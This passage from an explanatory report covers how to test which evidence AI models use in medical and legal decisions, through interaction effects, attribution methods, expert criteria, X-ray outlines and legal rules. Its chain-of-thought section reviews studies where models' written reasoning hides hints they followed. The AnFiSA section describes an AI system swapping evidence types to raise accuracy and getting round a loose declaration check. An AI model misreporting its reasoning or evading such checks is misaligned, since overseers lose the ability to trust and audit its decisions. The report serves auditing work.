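where |S| is the number of units in S. The formula takes the output for the whole set and subtracts whatever its smaller subsets already account for. For two units it becomes

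I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

If v(∅) = 0, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 0.5 and v(ab) = 3, then I(ab) = 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so half of the final output arises only when both units are present. Game theorists call I(ab) the Harsanyi dividend. As *HarsanyiNet* (2023) explains, the dividends of all the subsets add up to the total change in the output, here 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.

Testing one unit at a time can't isolate the joint effect. Adding each unit by itself to an empty input gives 1 and 0.5, which leaves half of the output unexplained. Deleting each unit from the full input gives 2.5 and 2, which add up to 4.5 because both deletions remove the joint effect. The deletion results also don't establish that a joint effect exists. They would be the same if v(∅) were −1.5 and the other values were unchanged, but the interaction would then be zero.

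With redundant evidence, the interaction is negative. If a alone, b alone and both together all give 3, then I(ab) = −3, but deleting either one changes nothing. Delaunay tested this by giving models explicit rules, such as classifying a note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. Leave-one-out ranked the code words top only 64% of the time, compared with 97–99% for two versions of SHAP, an attribution method explained below. When the rule required both code words, every method did well. Once a tester knew which two words to check, the sign of the interaction distinguished "either" from "both" in 98–100% of cases.

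A prohibited input can also interact with another input, changing how much that input affects the output. In a made-up sepsis model, raising lactate from 1 to 4 adds 10 points of risk for an insured patient but only 4 for an uninsured one, and insurance makes no difference when lactate is normal. The interaction between insurance and lactate is 4 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −6 points. A tester who swapped insurance status only in records with normal lactate would pass the model, even though it gives less warning for uninsured patients who are in danger. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* applies the formula to phrases that legal experts had marked as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden.

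 In that 2024 paper, any combination that includes a forbidden phrase counts as unreliable, even if the rest of it is relevant.

The main obstacle is the number of subsets to test, which grows from 32 with five units to more than a million with 20. Stopping at pairs reduces the 20-unit case to 211 runs but may miss larger combinations. In the diagnostic audit by Liao and colleagues, single-unit tests found none of the 11 interactions that medical reviewers had judged invalid, and tests of pairs found four.

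The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose two findings each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but the probabilities are 0.50 with neither finding, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, an interaction of −0.28. Delaunay found that log-odds were better for identifying "either" rules and probabilities were better for "both" rules. A specification that sets a tolerance for interactions therefore has to include the scale.

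### Attribution scores

LIME, a widely used attribution method, deletes random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a weighted sum that approximately reproduces the results. SHAP averages the change each unit makes over every order in which the units could be added. In the example above, unit a adds 1 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its score is 1.75. Unit b scores 1.25. The scores add up to the full output of 3, but they don't show that half of it was a joint effect.

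The methods can rank the evidence for the same prediction differently. For the stroke note, LIME ranked "droop" first and "ambulance" fifth, while KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores, ranked "droop" fifth and "ambulance" second. If a specification listed how a patient arrives as irrelevant, KernelSHAP's ranking would suggest a serious violation and LIME's a smaller one.

Agreement with the experts is the wrong basis for choosing a method. On the smallest Qwen-based model in Delaunay's audit, 55% of the words ranked highest by leave-one-out were in clinically relevant sentences, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP was better at finding words whose removal changed the prediction.

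The methods disagree partly because they are used to answer different questions. Nguyen calls the full statement of the question an Attribution Contract. It specifies the output to explain, the score to explain (such as a probability or its logarithm), what stays fixed, which inputs can receive credit, and how the model generates the output.

For the sepsis model, a contract might specify the log-odds of sepsis in the 8 a.m. prediction, computed in a single pass. The rest of the record would stay fixed, and only the five listed units could receive credit.

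Nguyen measured how much these choices matter by applying one attribution method to a small language model's answers to 120 questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the credit, and the question 25%. When Nguyen held those words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked pieces of the prompt changed. Explaining a word's probability instead of the model's raw score for it had a similarly large effect.

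A developer who ignores the contract can end up investigating the wrong fault. Suppose a model's summary contains an invented fact, and most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary. The credit scores only measure what helped to predict the next word, so they don't establish that the source document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the written words fixed and give credit only to the document.

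A model's answer to one question can depend on the other questions in the request. Delaunay found that asking one model two questions together, instead of separately, changed 15.2% of its answers to one of them. Testers should therefore send requests in the form the hospital will use.

Stating the contract does not guarantee a useful answer. Nguyen cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a class of popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious inputs, though the proof does not show that they usually fail. In Nguyen's own experiment, deleting inputs in the order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the words tested. Attribution scores are a reasonable way to choose which units to test first, but a high score alone is not enough to establish a violation.

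### Evidence that matters only when other conditions hold

Evidence that a written rule requires may have no effect on a particular decision. If a rule requires applicants to be both resident and employed, evidence of residency can decide the case for an applicant who has a job but makes no difference for one who doesn't. A tester who deleted the residency evidence from an unemployed applicant's case and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores residency.

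Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, studied whether models can recognize this difference. They adapted cases about contracts and eligibility rules, and split each decision into two steps. First, the evidence determines whether each condition is satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. Then the rule combines the conditions into a decision. They edited one piece of evidence at a time by removing, reversing, weakening or strengthening it, or by replacing it with a relevant alternative or something irrelevant. They also paraphrased evidence and inserted distracting text as controls. Of the edits that changed a condition's status, 53.0% left the decision unchanged.

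They then trained a small model on the results and asked it whether changing a given piece of evidence could change the decision, without showing it any edited version. It was right 68.28% of the time on 207 test cases, compared with 60.07% for the same model without the training. The improvement is modest, and always answering "no" would have scored 58.9%, since that was the correct answer in 122 cases.

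Models did much better when shown the edit. Given the case before and after the edit, along with the original decision, the full trained system detected changes in the decision with a balanced accuracy of 90.83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the untrained model reached 82.59%. But the trained system reported false changes on the control edits more often than a competing method did.

The correct answers in this study come from the rule, so the 68.28% measures how well a model identifies the evidence that should be decisive, not which evidence drives its own decisions. A model that can identify decisive evidence could help testers pick cases in which a given piece ought to matter, but they would still have to edit the evidence and run the model under test. Zhang and colleagues edited only one piece of evidence at a time, so their method also leaves out redundant evidence.

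### The model's stated reasons

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating a reasoning model's chain of thought, its intermediate text, as a faithful explanation. Each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the steps, the text has to disclose every important cause, and the reasoning has to be sound. The fourth condition fits poorly with the others, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues say this condition isn't strict.

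Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers insert a hint, such as a suggested answer, into the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In results that Barez and colleagues review, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hint about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate below 20% for reasoning models. But the rate varies widely between experiments. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the intermediate text mentioned the hint in more than half of cases.

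Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness. Text that omits a hint may still describe other steps that mattered. Success with hints also may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hints.

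Other failures call for different tests. A careful reader can catch a model that writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it had partly used a shortcut resembling a lookup table, which a reader could not have learned from the text.

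Tools that describe a model's internal activity are not yet a dependable way to tell which evidence it used. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change that model's behavior. Three such tools did not improve its predictions. The study excluded methods that alter the internal activity, and those might do better.

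Researchers can also edit the intermediate text and see whether the answer changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows that this test needs a control, because disrupting the text's format can change the answer regardless of what the text says. The content of the reasoning had a modest but statistically reliable effect compared with neutral filler. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. Written reasons may therefore reveal least about which evidence a model used in easy cases.

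A correct answer is not evidence that the stated reasons are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so an auditor who checked the reasons only for wrong answers could miss many unfaithful ones. The paper also found that the final step was less faithful when the model was more uncertain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

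The intermediate text can still supply predictions to test. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the factors the text called decisive and checks whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If a model writes that lactate settled the diagnosis, a tester can lower the lactate value and run the model again. But this tests only the evidence the model mentions. Models are least likely to cite prohibited inputs, so testers have to swap those inputs whether or not they appear in the text.

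### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the specification says about the evidence.

| The specification says | Suitable test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| This field must have no influence | Swap its value in many different records | Include records where other warning signs are present |
| A higher value should raise the output | Swap in several values, in order | Avoid cases where the output is already near its limit |
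| These findings should settle this case | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Compare with an empty input and look for redundant evidence |
| These findings count only together | Interaction effect | Fix the scale in advance |
| This condition is part of a rule | Edit the evidence for that condition | Choose cases where the condition can change the decision |
| The explanation must cite accepted reasons | Compare the explanation with the specification | Test separately whether those reasons affected the output |

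A task-level specification such as the sepsis table mostly needs swap tests, because each row's prediction applies to every patient. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests suit case-level specifications, because experts have already marked the evidence to keep or remove. Both kinds of specification should name their tests in advance, if only because a developer who chose the tests afterwards could pick the most favorable ones.

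The tolerance also has to suit the kind of output. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. With so few responses, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as large as 13 percentage points. They counted an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15.

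The sepsis table allows insurance status to move the risk by only 0.5 percentage points. If a model answered just "yes" or "no", and said "yes" about 10% of the time, a tester would need roughly 29,000 answers to each version to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point. Testers need far fewer runs if the developer lets them read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, as Liao and colleagues did.

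## How do medical experts write these specifications?

Medical researchers have produced several kinds of document that partly serve as reference specifications, though none has all the parts of the constructed sepsis table. These documents differ in what the experts write down and what a tester can compare with it.

| What the experts write | What it applies to | Does it give a direction? | Can it rule evidence out? | What testers compare with it |
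|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for good reasons | Every case of one task | Usually | No | The model's explanation |
| Roles for findings | A finding paired with a diagnosis | Yes | As irrelevant | Changes in the model's output |
| Types of evidence a rule should use | One decision rule | No | Not yet | The text of the rule |
| Outlines on an X-ray | One image | No | No | A heat map |
| Rubrics | One conversation | Rarely | Sometimes | The model's answer |

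### Criteria for a whole task

Havaldar and colleagues worked with ten experts, five of them surgeons or other clinicians, to develop criteria for seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, they had o3, an OpenAI model, search the literature and draft a list of criteria with citations. The experts then deleted wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones, and refined the list over at least two rounds.

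One medical task is to predict, from the first two hours of an emergency department record, whether a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The final list has nine criteria. The lactate criterion begins, "Serum lactate ≥2 mmol/L within the first 2 hours signals tissue hypoperfusion" (too little blood reaching the tissues). It gives a threshold, a time window and a medical reason, and it implies a direction. But it gives no role or tolerance, so a tester couldn't use it to decide whether a model that ignores lactate has failed, or how far a high value should raise the predicted risk.

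Several of the criteria combine measurements. A patient meets the criterion for SIRS, a sign of inflammation throughout the body, by having abnormal values for any two of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Another criterion uses the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. If a tester raises the heart rate from 85 to 120 in a patient whose systolic pressure is 110, the patient gains a SIRS abnormality and the shock index rises from 0.77 to 1.09, past its threshold of 1.0. Because changing the heart rate can affect both criteria, a specification built from this list would need the raw measurements as its evidence units.

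The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good. Much of the sepsis list consists of published clinical scores, which are easy to find in a literature search and which physicians have little reason to rewrite. The experts may also have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. An expert who reads a plausible list may check each line without considering what a list written from scratch would have contained. Havaldar and colleagues had no comparison group of experts who wrote criteria without a draft, so they can't separate the two explanations. The 90% is also an average over all the domains, and it doesn't count the criteria that experts added.

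The review seems to have missed a problem with one sepsis criterion. The criterion treats early antibiotics or blood cultures as grounds for predicting sepsis, because they show that a clinician suspects a serious infection. But the dataset counts a patient as a sepsis case only if a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics provides evidence of infection. The criterion therefore rewards a model for citing part of the outcome's definition. The commercial sepsis model described earlier may have had the same problem with antibiotics.

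The criterion is medically sound, since a colleague's suspicion is informative, but it is wrong for a system that should warn staff before they suspect anything. An expert checking whether each line is correct would approve it, but might not if asked whether this model should use it. That doesn't prove that the draft anchored the experts, because physicians could have written the same line themselves. A better test would be to plant a few wrong criteria in a draft and count how many the experts delete, or to have half the experts write their own list before seeing the draft.

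Havaldar and colleagues also don't require experts to agree. Their experts reached consensus, but the software lets a user replace the criteria with another expert's. This is convenient for a hospital with its own priorities, but for an audit, someone has to fix the choice of criteria beforehand, just like the choice of tests.

### Scoring explanations against the criteria

The scoring is automatic. A language model, GPT-5-mini in the main experiments, splits an explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions. It discards claims that the patient's record doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. It then collects the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim keeps the highest score of any group it belongs to, and a discarded claim gets 0. The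 explanation's score is the average:

score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where n is the number of claims and aᵢ is the score of claim i. Here is a constructed example for a patient whom a model considers at high risk of sepsis:

| Claim in the explanation | Judgment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39.1°C | With the heart rate, completely matches SIRS | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | With the temperature, completely matches SIRS | 1 |
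| Lactate is somewhat high | Partial match, because it gives no value | 0.5 |
| The platelet count is high | No match, because the criterion concerns low platelets | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Not in the record | 0 |

The explanation scores 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The grouping step exists because the experts objected to an earlier version that judged each claim separately. Some criteria, such as SIRS, depend on several facts together. The experts also found a scale in steps of 0.1 too fine, because nobody could define the difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

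The score measures what share of the stated reasons the experts would accept, so it doesn't penalize missing reasons. If the model had given only the temperature and heart rate, its explanation would have scored 1, even if the patient's lactate was dangerously high. The formula has no counterpart to the "required" role in a reference specification.

Havaldar and colleagues scored six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with four styles of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.77 on the three medical tasks, compared with 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology. On sepsis, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. The scoring was also least certain for sepsis. When pairs of trained annotators, who were doctoral students in machine learning, checked the scoring, their agreement was lowest on sepsis of the seven tasks, with a kappa of 0.35. Differences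 of a few hundredths between models on sepsis therefore mean little.

Explanation scores had little relation to accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best-scoring sepsis explanations (0.562) but was right in only 58.8% of cases, in a test where half the patients had sepsis. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 67.6% when prompted to reason step by step, but its explanations scored 0.395. Across tasks and prompts, most correlations between score and accuracy were small or statistically insignificant. A weak correlation may still exist, because a test with 100 cases has an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20.

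In one medical task, the researchers' definition of the outcome could also hide a link. The experts wrote criteria for cardiac arrest, such as particular changes in the heart's electrical signal. But the dataset marks a patient as positive when three or more vital signs are abnormal within a two-minute window, whether or not the heart stops. A model could therefore give excellent reasons for expecting a cardiac arrest and still be marked wrong.

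The scores cover only the reasons a model states. The criteria could also guide swap tests of the evidence it actually uses, such as raising lactate from 1.5 to 3 mmol/L, which crosses the threshold, but Havaldar and colleagues didn't run such tests. The sepsis expert they interviewed also cautioned that physicians reason more flexibly than scoring systems do, since a patient just below every threshold can still be very ill.

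### Roles that depend on the diagnosis

A specification for one outcome can give each finding a single role. That doesn't work when a model has to choose among many diagnoses, because a rash supports lupus but has no bearing on a hernia. Liao and colleagues therefore define the role of a finding relative to one candidate diagnosis:

- Supporting evidence should usually make the model favor the diagnosis more.
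- Evidence for a competitor may make the model favor it less.
- Excluding or negated evidence counts against the diagnosis or reports that a finding is absent.
- Background or risk evidence, such as family history, changes how likely the diagnosis was to begin with.
- Likely irrelevant or local evidence "should have little direct effect without a clinical bridge to the diagnosis".

These are expectations, and a finding that departs from one isn't automatically a fault. Physicians did not assign the roles finding by finding. For the main dataset, DDXPlus, software derived them from existing fields that list which symptoms and past conditions go with each disease. Medical reviewers later judged what the models had done.

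The audit covered five open models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, some of them trained specifically for medicine. It used 500 structured cases from DDXPlus and 200 case reports from each of two other datasets, CupCase and MedCase. For each DDXPlus case, the researchers selected eight findings, showed the model every possible subset of them, and recorded its preference for a diagnosis:

margin = log-probability of the diagnosis − log-probability of its strongest rival

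They then calculated the interaction effects of up to three findings at a time. Most of these interactions made medical sense. In each of the five models, ordinary support for a diagnosis and competition between diagnoses accounted for 87–90% of the total interaction strength on DDXPlus. A negative interaction is often medically appropriate, since a cough that supports pneumonia should lower the model's preference for asthma if the other findings also support pneumonia.

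The rules marked an interaction as suspicious if, for example, it included an absent finding and raised support for the diagnosis. To check such labels, five reviewers with medical doctorates judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model had produced them or how the software had labeled them. All five agreed on 77% of the interactions, and they settled the rest by discussion. In total, they judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or similar to shortcuts.

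All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 that the software had labeled as misuse of negated or absent findings. The reviewers considered the other nine valid, so the rule was a good guide to possible faults but could not establish on its own that an interaction was invalid. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious interactions in the sample of 130, so 11 out of 130 is not an error rate for these models.

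In several of the invalid cases, the fact that a patient had not traveled recently increased a model's support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome. The reviewers saw the list of candidate diagnoses and the rest of the case, and found no reason for the absence of travel to favor these diagnoses. It would be a good reason to prefer asthma if the strongest rival were malaria, because the margin compares a diagnosis with its strongest rival.

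The effect on whole cases was small. In a follow-up test, the researchers removed the travel field, marked it as unspecified, or reversed it. In cases where the field had been prominent, 11.6% of the edits caused a large change, compared with 5.6% in cases where it had not been. The figures cover only cases that the model had originally diagnosed correctly.

The skin findings were more complicated. Some models combined the color or peeling of a rash with abdominal pain in a way that raised support for an inguinal hernia, in which tissue bulges through the wall of the lower abdomen, even though a rash is no evidence of a hernia. Yet in one representative case where hernia was the correct diagnosis, deleting the skin fields raised the margin for hernia by 2.25, which multiplied its probability relative to its strongest rival by about nine. Together, the skin fields had been lowering support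 for hernia, apparently by making skin diseases and allergies look more likely. A tester who had looked only at the suspicious combination would have got the direction of the fault wrong. In a patient with lupus, deleting the skin fields lowered the margin by 7.50, as it should, because skin findings are real evidence of lupus.

Roles are less useful for catching evidence that a model relies on too heavily. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, is a legitimate reason to consider that diagnosis. When the researchers deleted the phrase naming the disease from the family history, the margin fell by 9.50 in one model, whose top diagnosis stayed the same, and by 6.13 in another, whose top diagnosis changed. The role "background evidence" gives the right direction for both effects but doesn't limit their size, so neither result would count as a violation unless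 the specification also set a tolerance.

The order of events matters most for anyone who wants to freeze such a document. The general rules for roles came before the results, but the reviewers decided whether an interaction was valid after seeing its direction and strength. Hiding the model's identity kept them from favoring a particular developer but did not prevent hindsight, because a physician who sees that two findings jointly raised support for a disease can often think of a reason for it. The nine flagged interactions that the reviewers accepted may be medically sound or the product of hindsight, and the study provides no way to tell which.

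Writing down every verdict beforehand would take a great deal of work. A case with eight findings has 92 combinations of up to three (8 single findings, 28 pairs and 56 triples), so 500 such cases would require 46,000 judgments for the correct diagnoses alone. It would be more realistic to specify in advance only whether each single finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely, as medical educators do for new findings in the Script Concordance Test. Reviewers could judge the combinations later, and the report could label those verdicts as made after the fact.

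### Limits on types of evidence

Experts can also specify the kind of evidence a decision should use, without judging individual findings. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in AnFiSA, an open-source platform for finding genetic variants that may cause disease. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Each person has millions, and nearly all are harmless.

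AnFiSA holds more than 100 kinds of information about variants, and experts have classified each kind in four ways:

- Its purpose, such as evidence of harm or a check on the quality of the data.
- Its field of knowledge, such as population genetics.
- Its scale, such as a single variant or a whole gene.
- The method that produced it, such as observation of patients or a computer prediction.

A geneticist first states a rule in ordinary language, for example that variants found in more than 1% of people are too common to cause a rare disease. A programmer then translates it into code. Together they add a declaration of the evidence the rule should use, in this case evidence from population genetics at the scale of a single variant. Bouzinier and colleagues call these declarations meta-predicates because they are statements about the conditions in a rule.

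The rules run in order, and the first one whose condition holds decides the outcome. In a demonstration on public data from one family, the rules reduced 5,628,753 variants to 55 that deserved a closer look. One of the 55 is a change of a single DNA letter, from C to T, in a gene called OBSCN. It went through 14 steps, a condensed version of the 21 in the software:

| Steps | Condition | Type of evidence | Outcome for this variant |
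|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Poor data quality, or a repetitive stretch of DNA | Data quality; human genetics | Not rejected |
| 3–4 | Flagged by special software for new mutations or for missing or repeated DNA | Data quality | Not selected |
| 5–8 | Common in the population, or found in people who have no other version of that stretch of DNA | Population genetics | Not rejected |
| 9 | Outside the parts of a gene that code for protein, and unlikely to affect how the cell processes them | Functional genetics | Not rejected |
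| 10–11 | Already known to be benign | Human genetics, from patients | Not rejected |
| 12–13 | Present in both copies of the gene, or inherited through the X chromosome | Pattern of inheritance | Not selected |
| 14 | One of two different variants that affect both copies of the gene | Pattern of inheritance | Selected |

A geneticist who disagrees with the result can see that step 14 determined it and that the variant had passed every earlier filter. Because the rules are the whole system, the trace is a complete account of the decision, and nobody has to test whether it is faithful.

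The software checks evidence types earlier, when it loads the rules, before it processes any variant. Bouzinier and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that selects variants listed as disease-causing in a database of clinical reports. The rule declares that it uses clinical evidence from human genetics at the scale of a single variant. Suppose an AI system finds that accuracy on the training data improves if the rule instead uses PolyPhen, a program that predicts whether a variant damages a protein. The software rejects the new rule because PolyPhen's output has a different field, scale and method from those declared. Developers can still make the change, but only by altering the declaration, which makes the change of evidence visible. They also have to prevent the AI system from altering the declaration.

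The current check is easy to get around. A rule passes if

for every declared type, at least one variable in the rule has that type

so nothing requires every variable to match. If the AI system had kept the database and added PolyPhen as an alternative ("listed as disease-causing or predicted to be damaging"), the database would have satisfied all three declarations and the new evidence would have slipped through. Bouzinier and colleagues chose the loose version deliberately, because many existing rules mix types of evidence and a strict check would reject too many of them. They have not yet built declarations that exclude evidence. Their example of a rule that may not use a patient's postcode or insurance type is only a sketch, so AnFiSA could not yet enforce the insurance row of the sepsis table.

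The result also depends on how the experts classified each kind of information, which is not always obvious. They placed PolyPhen under population genetics because it relies on comparisons across populations, although many people think of it as a predictor of what a protein does. The published account lists the method for population frequencies as "experimental, other" in the trace but as statistical genetics elsewhere. A rule that declared one of these methods would fail if the software's dictionary contained the other. A rule can also use the right type of evidence with a badly chosen threshold, which the check does not cover.

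The check works by reading the names of the variables in each rule, so it would not transfer directly to a neural network, which has no such rules. A network combines all its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, so no line of code shows whether lactate or the ward code decided the answer. Developers can check the list of inputs and delete some of them, but a permitted input may still be a proxy for a deleted one. An X-ray or a nurse's note has no separate named fields to check or delete.

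Bouzinier and colleagues suggest extracting readable rules from a network and checking those. The check applies in full only if the hospital then uses the rules in place of the network. Otherwise, it covers only an approximation of the network, which may rely on inputs that the rules leave out. Having an AI system write the rules in the first place avoids this problem. The platform is still a proof of concept, and nobody has measured whether the declarations reduce errors in practice.

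### Regions marked on X-rays

Radiologists can specify the evidence in an image by outlining it. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) built the CheXlocalize dataset for *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. It contains outlines of ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for the test images, and three others outlined the same findings separately so that the researchers could compare a model with a second group of experts. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients, according to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which used it to test whether language models that accept images can locate a disease.

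Each entry in such a dataset is an outline drawn on one image and labeled with the name of a finding. The radiologists already knew which findings were present when they drew the outlines, so an outline records where a finding is, but not how a radiologist would decide whether it is present.

Saporta and colleagues compared the outlines with heat maps, which color the parts of an image that an attribution method scores as important to a model's prediction. They measured the match as

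overlap = area inside both regions / area inside either region

which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for separate ones. In the July 2022 version of the study, the best combination of model and heat map had an average overlap 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76.2% lower. For two of the ten findings, the heat maps matched the reference outlines better than the second group did. A model could also be accurate without a good match. It detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the overlap for them was only 0.163.

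A poor match may mean that the model used the wrong part of the image, or that the heat map misrepresented what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these causes apart.

A good match between a heat map and the radiologists' region can also be misleading. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the highlighted part of each heat map, then moved the box elsewhere, such as to the center of the image, without changing its size. If the moved box matches the radiologists' region just as often, the original match is no evidence that the heat map located the disease. For an enlarged heart, one of these placements matched every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place and the test required only a small overlap.

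In an older collection of X-rays, two standard kinds of heat map beat this control on two to four of the seven remaining findings. On CheXlocalize, they beat it on two or three of the eight to ten testable findings. Radiologists beat it on four to seven of seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group served as the reference. The test can therefore be passed, and the heat maps' poor results come from a problem with the heat maps or the models.

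Qiu also built a new kind of heat map by combining a standard one with a map of where the X-ray differs from those of other patients. It matched the radiologists' regions more often than the two standard heat maps did, but it was the least faithful to the model when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the model's output changed. The map of differences comes from a separate network, and partly shows where the image is unusual regardless of what the model under test is doing. A developer who picked the heat map by its match with the experts would therefore have ended up with the one least faithful to the model.

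Even a faithful heat map would be an incomplete test, because an outline leaves out much of what a specification should contain:

- It doesn't identify what inside the region matters. A chest tube can run through the outline of a collapsed lung, so a model that detects the tube may produce a perfect heat map.
- It doesn't forbid the use of anything outside the region. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing it with the width of the chest, which lies outside an outline of the heart.
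- It doesn't work for every disease. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis, one that physicians don't make from the image alone.

The size of the marked region also depends partly on the radiologist's habits. Qiu found that the second group's outlines had a median area of 68% of the reference outlines, although both groups had the same instructions. If a specification required a model to use "the marked region and nothing else", whether it could use the tissue at the edge would depend on which radiologists drew the outlines.

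Radiologists' outlines of disease would be more useful as instructions for editing an image. A tester could replace the outlined tissue with normal-looking tissue and check whether the model stops reporting the disease, then remove a chest tube and check that the model's report stays the same. Radiologists would therefore have to outline both the disease and the things a model should ignore, such as the tube.

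### Rubrics for single conversations

Physicians write rubrics for models that answer medical questions in free text. Each rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench is a prominent example. Havaldar and colleagues note that its rubrics are case-level, so each applies to a single conversation.

Consider a constructed rubric for a person who writes that they have a sudden, extremely severe headache. A physician might list three things the answer should do:

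- Advise going to an emergency department immediately.
- Ask whether the person takes blood thinners.
- Avoid attributing the headache to stress.

The advice to seek emergency care is a conclusion, and the rubric doesn't require the model to base it on the headache being sudden. A model that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency department would satisfy the item. The question about blood thinners is more interesting as a specification of evidence because it concerns information the model lacks and should seek. Criteria lists, roles and outlines can't express this because they all start from a fixed record. The last item forbids a conclusion rather than the use of an input.

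A rubric can also test whether a cited reason applies to the patient. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that checks medical answers for risks, includes a case adapted from HealthBench. An answer recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and cites a US guideline. But the patient's LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, and the guideline excludes people with levels above 190. The statin may well be the right treatment, so a rubric that covered only the recommendation would give the answer full marks, while one that also covered the cited reason would mark the citation as wrong. Neither rubric would show whether the guideline influenced the model's recommendation.

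To test which evidence a model uses, physicians could write a rubric for two versions of the same conversation. In the headache example, the second version would describe mild pain that has come and gone for years. They would state beforehand which parts of the answer should change and which should stay the same, and a tester would give the model both versions. A model that recommended the emergency department in both would fail, even though its first answer earned full marks.

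## How does law say which facts may count?

Lawyers who write a specification start with existing rules, whereas physicians usually have to turn clinical knowledge into rules. Statutes, regulations and precedents already state many of the facts a decision must rest on and some it must ignore, and most of them are older than any model a tester might check against them. They are only partial specifications, because they seldom give a fact a definite weight and never state how much a model's output may change.

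### Elements, admissibility and prohibited grounds

The elements of a claim are what a claimant has to prove to win. In a negligence case, they are usually that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage. Each element resembles a required row in the constructed sepsis table, except that elements can't compensate for one another. In the table, a very high lactate value can make up for a normal temperature, but a claimant who proves enormous damage and no breach loses. The elements also don't specify the evidence units. A skid mark or a witness may help to prove the breach, though no statute lists them.

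Rules of evidence determine what a court may hear. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Because this test is easy to meet, other rules exclude some relevant evidence. A judge may keep out evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice, and some kinds of evidence are inadmissible for particular purposes. For example, a claimant can't use a driver's liability insurance to prove that the driver was careless, but may use it to prove who owned the car.

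Whether the insurance policy may count therefore depends on what a party wants to prove with it. This makes it hard to test whether a model follows the rule. If deleting the policy changes the model's verdict, the tester still doesn't know whether the policy had affected the finding on carelessness or on ownership. It would help to have the model decide each element separately and to test each decision.

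Anti-discrimination laws go further and prohibit certain grounds for a decision. They are the closest legal counterpart to the insurance row in the sepsis table.

### Credit decisions in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans to people and businesses. As Democracy Forward's *Legal Action* recounts, Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating based on sex or marital status. It now also bars discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law.

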